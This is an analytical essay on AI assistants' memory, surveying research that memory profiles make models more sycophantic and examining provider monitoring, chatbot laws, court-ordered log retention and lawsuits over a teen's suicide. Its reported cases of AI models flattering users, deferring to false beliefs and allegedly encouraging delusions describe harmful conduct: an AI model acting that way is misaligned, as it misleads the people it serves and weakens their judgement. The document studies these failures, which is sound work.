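| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

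The changes are estimates in percentage points. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user in about 75% of its answers, up from 30% without one. Newer models have since replaced all five. The researchers built the profiles with a simple method of their own because they couldn't run the test on commercial assistants' memory features.

For the first three models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the full conversations it was based on. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions. Invented users expressed a misconception while chatting with an assistant, and models with a memory system later deferred to that misconception more than models given the old chats. The step that extracts memories from a conversation added substantially to this deference. One likely reason is that a transcript includes the assistant's correction as well as the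 user's mistake, while a one-line memory may keep only what the user believed.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false statements. With memory, it scored between about 38 and 44, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 89 to between 56 and 62. Systems that summarise the user did worst on the benchmark as a whole, mainly because they brought irrelevant personal details into answers. On sycophancy alone, systems that simply retrieve old text did about as badly with these two models. Hu and colleagues also found that the models internally gave stored memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after allowing for length.

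The most alarming figure comes from *PersistBench*, where the median model failed about 97% of the sycophancy cases. Each case combined a set of memories with a question whose answer shouldn't have depended on them. *PersistBench* used a search program to find combinations that make models fail, and counted a case as failed if any of the model's three answers was bad. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

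The control tests are more useful. With memory switched off for five of the models, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the model that graded the answers still had access to the memories and might have marked unrelated answers as agreeing with them. In a smaller test of 50 cases, replacing each person's memories with somebody else's reduced failure rates to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model.

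Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, ran a broader test with 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people and labelled whether each person's claim deserved agreement, so models were not penalized for agreeing with someone who was right. With no chat history, adding a one-paragraph profile of the person raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A different person's profile had little effect. Every model agreed more when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

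That range and GPT 5.1's result in the student experiment suggest that a provider can train a model to use a profile without becoming sycophantic. But GPT 5.1's successor, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases in *PersistBench*, the best result of the 18 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5%. Newer models seem to handle ordinary profiles well but still often fail when memories are chosen to mislead them. These figures are a poor guide to what an assistant would tell Ruth today, because Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models tested, all have successors already.

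### The memory or the instruction to use it

The evidence is mixed on why a profile has this effect. Jain and colleagues found that some models became more agreeable even after reading conversations that contained nothing about the user. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. They suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than what the profile contains. Yet in *PersistBench* and the Meta study, another person's memories had much less effect than the user's own.

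The choice of questions may explain this. Jain and colleagues asked about the same ten conflicts for every student, so a student's profile was seldom relevant to them. The other two teams wrote each question to fit a particular person or belief. An instruction to personalise could make a model more agreeable in general, and a relevant belief in memory could then give it something specific to agree with. Both effects could influence the answer to Ruth's question about her sister.

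Another experiment supports the idea that the instruction matters. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) used conflicts from the same Reddit forum, again ones where readers had blamed the person asking. They gave nine models a description of an invented user without telling them how to use it. A judging model then compared each answer with one written without the description. The personalised answers were more comforting in 63.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference, but they blamed the user about as much. The models and profiles differed from those in the student experiment, so the instruction may not be the whole explanation.

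Kelley and Riedl also found that the effect depends on the model's role in the conversation. When invented users asked for open-ended advice, the personalised answers were again more comforting, but they were usually less accepting of the user's description of the problem, and were the more accepting ones in only 26.8% of comparisons. Personal information apparently helped the models challenge the user's view.

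In debates, the models were more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. In a check on one model, basic facts such as age and education were enough to produce this effect. The researchers then ran ten-round arguments between two copies of a model. A description of the challenger didn't significantly increase how often the other copy abandoned its position, but arguments based on the challenger's supposed personal experience did, and so did arguments for an immediate wish against the challenger's own long-term goal.

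Ruth might therefore get a franker answer by asking for advice than by arguing with the assistant. A memory of earlier quarrels might help the assistant point out a pattern if she asked how to handle this one, but the assistant might well back down if she rejected its answer and described everything she had done for her father. The descriptions in this study covered traits such as age and personality but no past opinions or grievances, so a real memory of Ruth would give the assistant more to agree with.

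### Whether agreement keeps growing

These experiments mostly compare an assistant that has a memory with one that doesn't. They give good reason to expect a jump in agreement when a profile is added, but they don't follow an assistant's memory of one person as it grows from a month to a year. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to produce stronger mirroring, but they studied only two weeks.

They also looked at a subtler kind of mirroring, in which a model explains a subject from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. The students rated how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Giving the model their chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had worked out a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it hadn't worked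 them out at all. Longer use gives a model more chances to work out a user's politics, so this kind of sycophancy could plausibly grow over time.

A long record can also weaken a profile's influence. In the Meta study, the effect of a matching profile fell from 7 points to about 4 when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated science and maths questions separated it from the user's message. This helps little when an assistant loads the profile at the start of each new conversation, because the profile is then close to the first question. As the memory grows, it is also more likely to contain an old opinion relevant to the user's next question.

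### How people change with long use

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how people respond to an assistant with memory. They had 992 people talk to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received a summary of the earlier conversations. Another group's model received a description based on a long questionnaire each person had filled in beforehand. A control group's model kept no information about them from one day to the next.

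Over the days of the trial, repeated use brought people closer to the model, at about the same rate in all three groups. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, whether or not it remembered them. The researchers did not find that memory made people accept more impossible suggestions, describe their conversations as more intimate, feel more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice or regret what they had shared.

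The researchers also found a few small differences in exploratory analyses, which they didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested. People whose model had memory accepted slightly more of its *plausible* suggestions. The number of personal details in their messages also rose faster, although the difference in overall averages (3.34, compared with 3.04 in the control group) narrowly missed significance. These participants didn't report revealing more, so they may not have noticed. But at the end of the trial, they were less inclined than the control group to say that people should feel free to seek advice or care from chatbots.

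In the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than people in the control group, even though the memory group's model had no memory to use yet. The researchers think the instructions to personalise may have caused this, which fits what Jain and colleagues suspected about sycophantic answers.

The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the questionnaire group remained comfortable asking friends and experts. The difference between the questionnaire and control groups was statistically significant only for experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model seems more like a machine when it works from a questionnaire and more like a friend when it recalls an earlier conversation.

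The trial can't show whether it matters who holds the memory, because Google's researchers held both kinds of information and decided how the model used them. It compared what people declared with what a system had summarised. Supporters of user-held memory might still like this result, since a questionnaire resembles a profile that people write about themselves, but the participants answered the questions to join a study and weren't managing their own profiles. The researchers had also told every version of the model to avoid heightening people's emotions, after seeing it do so in a pilot, and to avoid the kind of guess Ruth's assistant made, about traits that people hadn't stated.

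In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much the model flattered people, which the trial had not done. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often involving doubtful choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people as before.

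The drop seems to come from people comparing the AI with the humans in their lives. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by those humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

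The researchers in this experiment reset the AI's chat history after every conversation, yet people felt better understood by it as the weeks went on. So people can grow attached to an assistant without memory, and flattery can make their friends seem less satisfying without any stored profile. Changing who holds the memory wouldn't prevent either effect. Memory could still make things worse indirectly, if it makes answers more sycophantic and sycophantic answers make human contact less satisfying. There is some evidence for each of these links, but these studies didn't test them together. The measured effects on people are also small, and would matter more across millions of users than for any one person.

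### The same text in different hands

Where a memory is stored doesn't affect how a model processes it. If Ruth's provider, a shared store and her own laptop each put the same sentence about her sister into the same model's context, with the same instructions and in the same position, the answers should be equally sycophantic. Running a smaller model at home doesn't obviously change how sycophantic the answers are either. In *PersistBench*, model size made little difference to sycophancy in the two model families compared.

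The instructions and the position do matter, though, and whoever writes the assistant's software decides both. If Ruth keeps her notes on a laptop but gives them to a company's assistant, the company still tells the model how to use them. She would need software she could change, such as OpenClaw, to add her own rule that the model must treat her opinions about other people as opinions. A similar instruction was among the better remedies in *PersistBench*. The instruction to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts reduced sycophancy without making the models ignore memories they needed.

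Memories that encourage sycophancy are hard to filter out because they are often relevant to the question. A filter can exclude Ruth's hospital worry when she asks about jobs, but her low opinion of her sister is relevant when she asks about her sister. In *PersistBench*, having a second model select the relevant memories reduced leakage between areas of life but left sycophancy almost unchanged. A very strict filter, which admitted only memories worded much like the question, cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the failure rate from 20% to 97% in cases where the models needed a memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) sets the more realistic goal of having the assistant work out when a stored belief or decision should guide an answer and when to limit, update or ignore it.

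Providers are in the best position to build that kind of judgement into a model, and they can test it on a scale that no user could. But they also have a reason to hold back, because a franker assistant might lose some of the users who prefer a sycophantic one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

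Jain and colleagues suggest checking for drift by comparing an assistant's answer with the one the same model gives without any context. Users whose provider holds their memory can already do a rough version of this. Ruth could ask about her sister in an ordinary chat, then ask again in an incognito Claude chat or an unpersonalised ChatGPT chat. If the assistant called Ruth blameless only in the ordinary chat, she would have good reason to suspect the memory.

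She should ask more than once each way, because answers vary. GPT-5.2 gave a sycophantic answer to 36% of the *PersistBench* cases on a single try. If each try had been independent, the share of cases with at least one bad answer in three would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.36)³ ≈ 0.74

The actual figure was 59%. Some cases therefore produced bad answers repeatedly, but others did so only occasionally, and a single comparison could easily miss those.

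Finding the line that is biasing an answer is much easier for someone who has the whole memory in a file. Suppose Ruth has 32 memories, about the average in the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues studied, and one of them is causing the bias. She could copy the file, remove half the lines and ask again. If the bias disappeared, the line would be in the half she had removed. Halving the remaining possibilities each time would find it in five rounds. Few people would do this by hand, but software on her laptop could do it with a few dozen model calls. It would work less well if several lines together caused the bias.

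If the provider held the memory, Ruth would have to delete real entries to run the same test, and she couldn't test anything the settings page didn't show. The provider could easily run the test for her, or run it across all its users to find out which kinds of memory cause the most trouble. People who keep their memory on their own devices would benefit from that research only if the provider published it.

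### Old mirroring in a new assistant

A user who is tired of being flattered might switch assistants. The new one won't have the opinions stored in the old one's memory, such as a view of the user's sister, unless the user transfers them.

Suppose Ruth complains that her sister is dodging her share of the work, and the assistant agrees. The system might then save "Ruth's sister avoids responsibility for their father," which records one side of a quarrel as fact. If Ruth later pasted her saved memories into another assistant and asked for help with a letter to her sister, the new assistant would start from the old one's judgment.

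The list might also describe how to treat Ruth. If she had often thanked the old assistant for kind words, it might have recorded that she "prefers encouraging feedback", even though she never asked for it. The new assistant could reasonably read that note as a request.

The student experiment came close to testing such a move. All the students had talked to GPT 4.1 Mini, which cleared users more often than any of the other models when it had no context. The profiles drawn from those conversations made Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more agreeable, although neither had talked to the students. So a memory from one assistant can make another more sycophantic. The experiment doesn't show that the first assistant's flattery was the cause, because a profile from a blunter assistant might have had the same effect. Jain and colleagues say they don't know whether conversations with a different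 model would have changed their results.

Moving Ruth's full chat history would expose more of her life than moving a profile, but it might carry over less of the sycophancy, since for three of the five models the full history raised agreement much less than a profile did. That advantage would disappear if the new assistant wrote a similar profile from the history.

Moving only some of the memory seems better. Ruth could bring the notes on her allergy, her job and how she likes her spreadsheets, and leave behind any judgments about her or other people. She would lose a little useful background, which she could explain again when it came up. A shared memory store makes a fresh start harder, because each new assistant reads what the others wrote unless she withholds some of it.

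### Editing out unwelcome truths

A user who can correct an assistant's memory can also make it more flattering. Suppose Ruth's memory contained the line "Ruth has put off this conversation with her sister twice and regretted it both times." This accurate line could lead an assistant to question a draft that avoids the subject again. But Ruth might see it on a bad evening and delete it. The next draft would probably be smoother, but nothing in it would remind her why she had wanted to write.

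It is unclear how often people would do this. Most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a sycophantic AI after three short conversations, but that is different from going through a file and removing criticism. A user who did remove it might get more agreement both because of the edited file and because of how they talk, since someone who deletes unwelcome facts may well sound closed to disagreement in conversation too. In the Meta study, models with no memory wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from people who seemed open to it.

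The risk that users will delete unwelcome truths isn't a good reason to leave the memory with a provider. The three main assistants already let users delete or correct at least some of their memories, so users can remove unwelcome truths there too. A provider that kept such lines for the user's own good would also keep its mistakes, because its software can't always distinguish a wrong guess from an unwelcome truth. Ruth deleted the line about stability in November because she thought it was wrong, and a provider would have had to know her better than she did to justify keeping it.

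Hasty deletions would do less harm if the software kept removed lines for a month and offered to restore them. Ruth could also save an instruction asking the assistant to present her sister's side before it drafts anything. On her own laptop, the instruction would stay until she removed it, though she might be most tempted to remove it when she needed it.

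## Who can check what the assistant and its provider do

If Ruth removed that instruction from her laptop, nobody else would know. This privacy is a large part of why people want to hold their assistant's memory themselves, but it also means nobody could warn her that her assistant had begun telling her only what she wanted to hear.

Each group that checks an assistant or its provider needs different records. Providers watch for danger and misuse. Users try to find out why the assistant gave a particular answer. Researchers and regulators examine whether a product works as its provider promises, and courts reconstruct events after someone has been harmed.

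| Who is checking | Records they need | Provider-held memory | Portable memory | Local memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Messages from many conversations | Provider has them | Each provider has the conversations on its own assistant | Provider has the requests sent to its model, or nothing if the model is local |
| User | Everything in the context when the model answered | Provider has it and shows the user part of it | User has the memory, but not each provider's instructions | User can save what the device sends, or the whole context if the model is local |
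| Researchers and regulators | Many users' records, and the provider's rules and tests | Provider has both; users can donate copies of their records | Users and several providers have the records | Users have the records; any provider has its own rules and tests |
| Courts | Dated transcripts, and the memory as it stood at the time | Provider, with some copies on users' devices | Users and several providers | User |

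### Danger that builds up over weeks

Few people would worry about Ruth's late-night remark in February. But if she had written something like it every night for six weeks and stopped mentioning her friends, anyone who read all the conversations would worry, even if no single message stood out. OpenAI says this is why it looks at patterns across conversations as well as single messages.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now carries safety information from one conversation to another. When a conversation suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a specially trained model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use it in a later conversation if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations,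 the updates raised the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%.

The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in the notes could do more harm than the line about stability, because it might lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question as a warning sign. OpenAI's post doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

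OpenAI designed the notes to be separate from ChatGPT's long-term memory. A provider could therefore keep them on a user whose assistant's memory is stored on a laptop, as long as the user's messages still reach the provider's model. When the user relies on a provider's model, storing memory locally weakens this kind of oversight much less than people might expect. The provider loses the ability to monitor across conversations only if it deletes each request after answering, or if the model runs on the user's own computer.

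Portable memory creates a different gap. When someone uses two assistants, each has only part of the record needed to notice a pattern, and any safety notes stay with the old provider if the person switches. A new provider could ask for those notes, but few people in distress would want to hand them over.

Other companies also monitor conversations. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a small model scans Claude chats for signs of suicide or self-harm and shows a list of helplines when it finds them. Its Clio system, announced a year earlier, uses a model to summarise conversations and group the summaries, so staff can study the groups without reading individual chats. Clio can reveal a new kind of misuse spread across thousands of accounts, which no user could spot from their own records.

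Any system that looks for rare dangers will produce false alarms. Suppose 500 of a provider's million users are in serious danger, and its detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 450 people who are in serious danger and 9,995 who aren't, so only about 4% of the flags will be right. If staff read the chats behind every flag, they will read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were flagged by mistake. Analyzing several weeks of chats together should reduce the false alarms, but it exposes more of each person's life.

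### What companion-chatbot laws require

American states have begun to require some monitoring of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have procedures for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, refer users at risk to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

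California's SB 243 followed, taking effect on 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. They also cover designs that keep people engaged, and Orrick notes that both let individuals sue. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states that had passed such laws by mid-2026.

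California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Memory makes a general assistant more likely to meet this definition. From July 2027, operators must tell the state how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. Officials can then question that figure without seeing anyone's chats.

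The laws place duties on whoever operates the chatbot. A company that sold a ready-made local assistant might count as an operator, but someone who downloads a model and runs it with free software is in effect their own operator, so the laws would do little for them.

### Warnings that stay on the device

A local assistant could still watch for danger. After each conversation, a small model on Ruth's laptop could label it as showing distress or not, and save only the date and the label. If this week's count of distress labels were far above last month's, the assistant could show her a helpline or offer to message a friend she had chosen in advance. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, and software on a laptop could easily do the same.

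False alarms matter less here because nobody reads the conversation. Ruth would see a message she didn't need and close it. The weaker detector is a drawback, though, since the home-sized model in the FENCE test missed about three times as much as Google's.

On-device warnings work for people who would accept help, and perhaps for children whose parents set the software up. They won't stop a user who plans to hurt someone, because that user can switch them off. With a fully local assistant, no staff can notice a new danger across many users, and no company can close an account. Losing these protections mainly affects people other than the user, so the user's consent doesn't settle whether the loss is acceptable.

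### Checking one answer

In November, Ruth might want to know why the assistant favoured the permanent post in June. She would need the context from June, including the memory, the provider's instructions and the name of the model. A memory profile that rewrites itself may no longer contain the relevant line, and ChatGPT's list of sources for an answer can be incomplete.

Software on Ruth's laptop could save every request exactly as it left the device. She could then see that the line about stability had gone out with her question about the two jobs. She still wouldn't see any instructions the provider added when the request arrived. The provider might also have replaced the model by the time she repeated the test without the line about stability.

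A user who runs a local model can keep the model file, the settings and the saved request, then run the same question again months later. No other arrangement lets a user check an old answer so thoroughly. But it requires a log of everything she asked, which would be as revealing as the chat history she may have been trying not to keep.

### Research with donated records

One user's records can't show whether a problem is common. The ChatGPT memory study by Dash and colleagues addressed this through data donation, in which people request their own records and share them with researchers.

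Each time ChatGPT saved a memory, the transcript in the files recorded a message from its "bio" tool that users wouldn't normally see. ChatGPT's official export has no list of saved memories, but Dash and colleagues used these messages to recover each memory and the remark that prompted it. The newer background process may not record memories as clearly.

Donated records also show extended use better than some public collections do. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes records donated by 300 people, whose conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a much larger public collection. A researcher studying how someone confides in an assistant over a year would learn little from such short conversations.

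With such records, researchers can check a company's description of its own product. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that users had directly requested 4.64% of them, close to the figure from Dash and colleagues. It contrasted this with an OpenAI help page that read, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." This is a fair criticism of what OpenAI emphasized, but the company hadn't hidden the practice, because it also stated in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request.

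Donating a full chat history exposes a lot to the researchers. Boeschoten, Mendrik and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving local analysis of digital trace data*, present software called PORT that reduces this exposure by processing the file on the participant's device first:

1. The participant requests a copy of their data from a company and downloads it.
2. They open the study's page in a web browser and select the file.
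3. A script written for the study runs inside the browser and extracts only what the researchers need.
4. The page displays the extracted data. Until this point, nothing has gone to the researchers.
5. If the participant agrees, PORT encrypts the extract and sends it.

Boeschoten and colleagues demonstrated PORT on simulated files. In one example, about travel during Covid lockdowns, the script turned a detailed Google location history into totals for places visited, time spent and distance travelled. A similar script could count how many of Ruth's memories came from health conversations without sending the researchers anything about the scan.

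Counting is easier than judging whether a memory is accurate, because judging requires a person or a model to read it. A small model on the participant's computer could do some of that reading, though it would probably make more mistakes than GPT-4o, which Dash and colleagues used. PORT also displays its script, but most participants couldn't tell from the code whether it took more data than it should. Boeschoten and colleagues acknowledge that people willing and able to complete all five steps are probably unlike the wider public, and suggest using survey answers to correct for some of the difference.

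People with local memory could donate more complete records without the provider's help. But donated records can't show what a company trained on or who read the chats. Regulators have to get that from the company. European privacy regulators can demand information and inspect premises. In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general planned to subpoena OpenAI after a mass shooting. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other state attorneys general announced lawsuits against the company on 14 October 2026. Officials can investigate one large company far more easily than they can investigate memory stored on a million laptops.

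### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence that the assistant had reproduced articles. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

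By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. As worded, the order also covered temporary chats.

If Ruth had deleted the hospital conversation in June 2025, a court order in a dispute about newspaper articles would have required OpenAI to keep it. She had no part in the case and could have prevented this only by avoiding the service. The order would not have covered a conversation with a local model.

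OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. That exception would have covered Ruth's deleted chat. OpenAI also agreed to preserve new logs from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

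The order to preserve logs was separate from the order to hand over a sample of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang required OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed, under a protective order restricting their use. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk despite these safeguards. Removing names may be enough for many chats, but a long account of a job search and a family quarrel could identify someone even with names removed.

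In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter that blocks copied articles and books. Logs from after the filter would make copying look rarer than it had been. By September, OpenAI was citing the original sample, which it had resisted producing, in its defence. It had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land.

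The publishers still doubted that they had received everything, and in July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Whatever the court decides, the dispute illustrates a weakness of provider-held records, since outsiders often have to rely on the provider to say what exists.

### Chat logs after a death

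Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and much of their case comes from his conversations with ChatGPT. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, they learned of the conversations only because they searched his devices after his death. OpenAI had the records, but the family's first evidence came from those devices.

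The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of the assistant as his "primary lifeline". His parents allege that ChatGPT used what it remembered to seem closer to him, but treated each new request as innocent. They also say OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of zero, despite months of warning signs.

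These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI relies on a "full reading" of the same chat history and says he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. A few quoted messages can't settle such a dispute, so both sides need the full transcript.

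If the allegations about the flags are right, the case also weakens the argument that provider-held memory keeps people safer. A central record can reveal a worsening pattern, but it protects people only if somebody acts on it. A program on the family's computer could also have counted the flagged messages, and might have alerted a parent if the family had agreed to that in advance. OpenAI's safety summaries came more than a year after Adam's death, and they address part of the failure his parents describe.

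The Raines' case is one of many. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026. Other families may have less evidence than the Raines. Fortune (2025) reported a claim, made in a lawsuit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, that OpenAI had declined to give her estate his full chat history. The publicly available chats included delusions about her but no specific discussion of killing her.

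A court can override a refusal like that. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and that she was in immediate danger from him. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If he had used a local model, her lawyers would have had to get the logs from him or his computer, and he could have deleted them first.

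### Records that users can lose or have to reveal

If a user holds the memory locally, the provider can't withhold it, but the user may face legal demands over it. Suppose Ruth's employer accused her of taking confidential payroll files to a rival. Its lawyers could ask for relevant records from her laptop, including what she had told the assistant about her job search. Once she expected a lawsuit, she might have a duty to keep those records. Deleting the line about stability could then look like destroying evidence, even if she did it only because the line was wrong. Software that automatically tidied the assistant's memory could cause the same problem without her noticing.

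Encrypting an assistant's memory may not protect someone whom the authorities can punish for refusing to unlock it. In Britain, the police can require someone to disclose the key to lawfully seized data, and refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. American state supreme courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination protects a phone's passcode. US border officers claim the power to search devices without a warrant.

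Officials can also demand memory that a provider holds, and the user may never find out. An American court can forbid a company from telling a customer that investigators have obtained their data. Ruth would usually learn of a demand for her laptop and could call a lawyer. A provider has more lawyers and may resist a broad demand, as OpenAI did, but it decides which demands to fight.

Records from a user's device are also easier to dispute. Ruth could edit a text file to make it look as if the assistant had given her dangerous advice. A provider could alter its own records too, though it would risk much more than Ruth would if an employee or a second copy exposed the change. Courts can best settle such disputes when both sides have a copy, which is an argument for letting users download their records even if the provider keeps the originals.

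### How much privacy oversight needs to cost

Privacy and oversight conflict in some cases. Wang's order kept chats that people had tried to delete, and a provider can't notice a dangerous pattern in conversations it never receives. But Ruth can check her assistant better when she holds the records herself, and researchers can learn from a count without seeing the transcripts behind it. Privacy and oversight conflict most when the danger is to somebody else, because the person holding the record may have a reason to hide it.

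A tamper-evident log would make user-held records more credible without giving anyone else the text. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry, using the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a calculation whose result changes if anyone alters the input. If Ruth rewrote an entry from February, its fingerprint and every later one would change. She could still recalculate the whole chain, so the software would need to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside service each day. The service would learn nothing about the text, but it could later confirm that the February entry hadn't changed since the deposit.

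To allow deletion, the chain can contain a fingerprint of each entry mixed with a random number, instead of the entry itself. If Ruth deletes the entry and the random number, the rest of the chain can still be checked, and nobody can test guesses about what the entry contained. A court would see that something was missing, but not what it was. The log can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that Ruth hadn't held some conversations elsewhere.

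She could then disclose records one at a time. To complain about the job advice, she could give a regulator the June request and answer, with fingerprints to show that she hadn't changed them, and leave out the hospital conversation. She could also name someone to receive her chats if she died, which would spare her family a dispute with the provider. If the memory were kept only on her laptop, that person would also need a key.

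Consent is weaker when the person asking has power over the user. An employer might request an assistant's logs as a condition of a job, and an abusive partner might demand them every evening. If these people could verify that a log was complete, the user would find it harder to hold anything back. Users should therefore be able to switch the log off, even though a court would then have less reason to trust their records.
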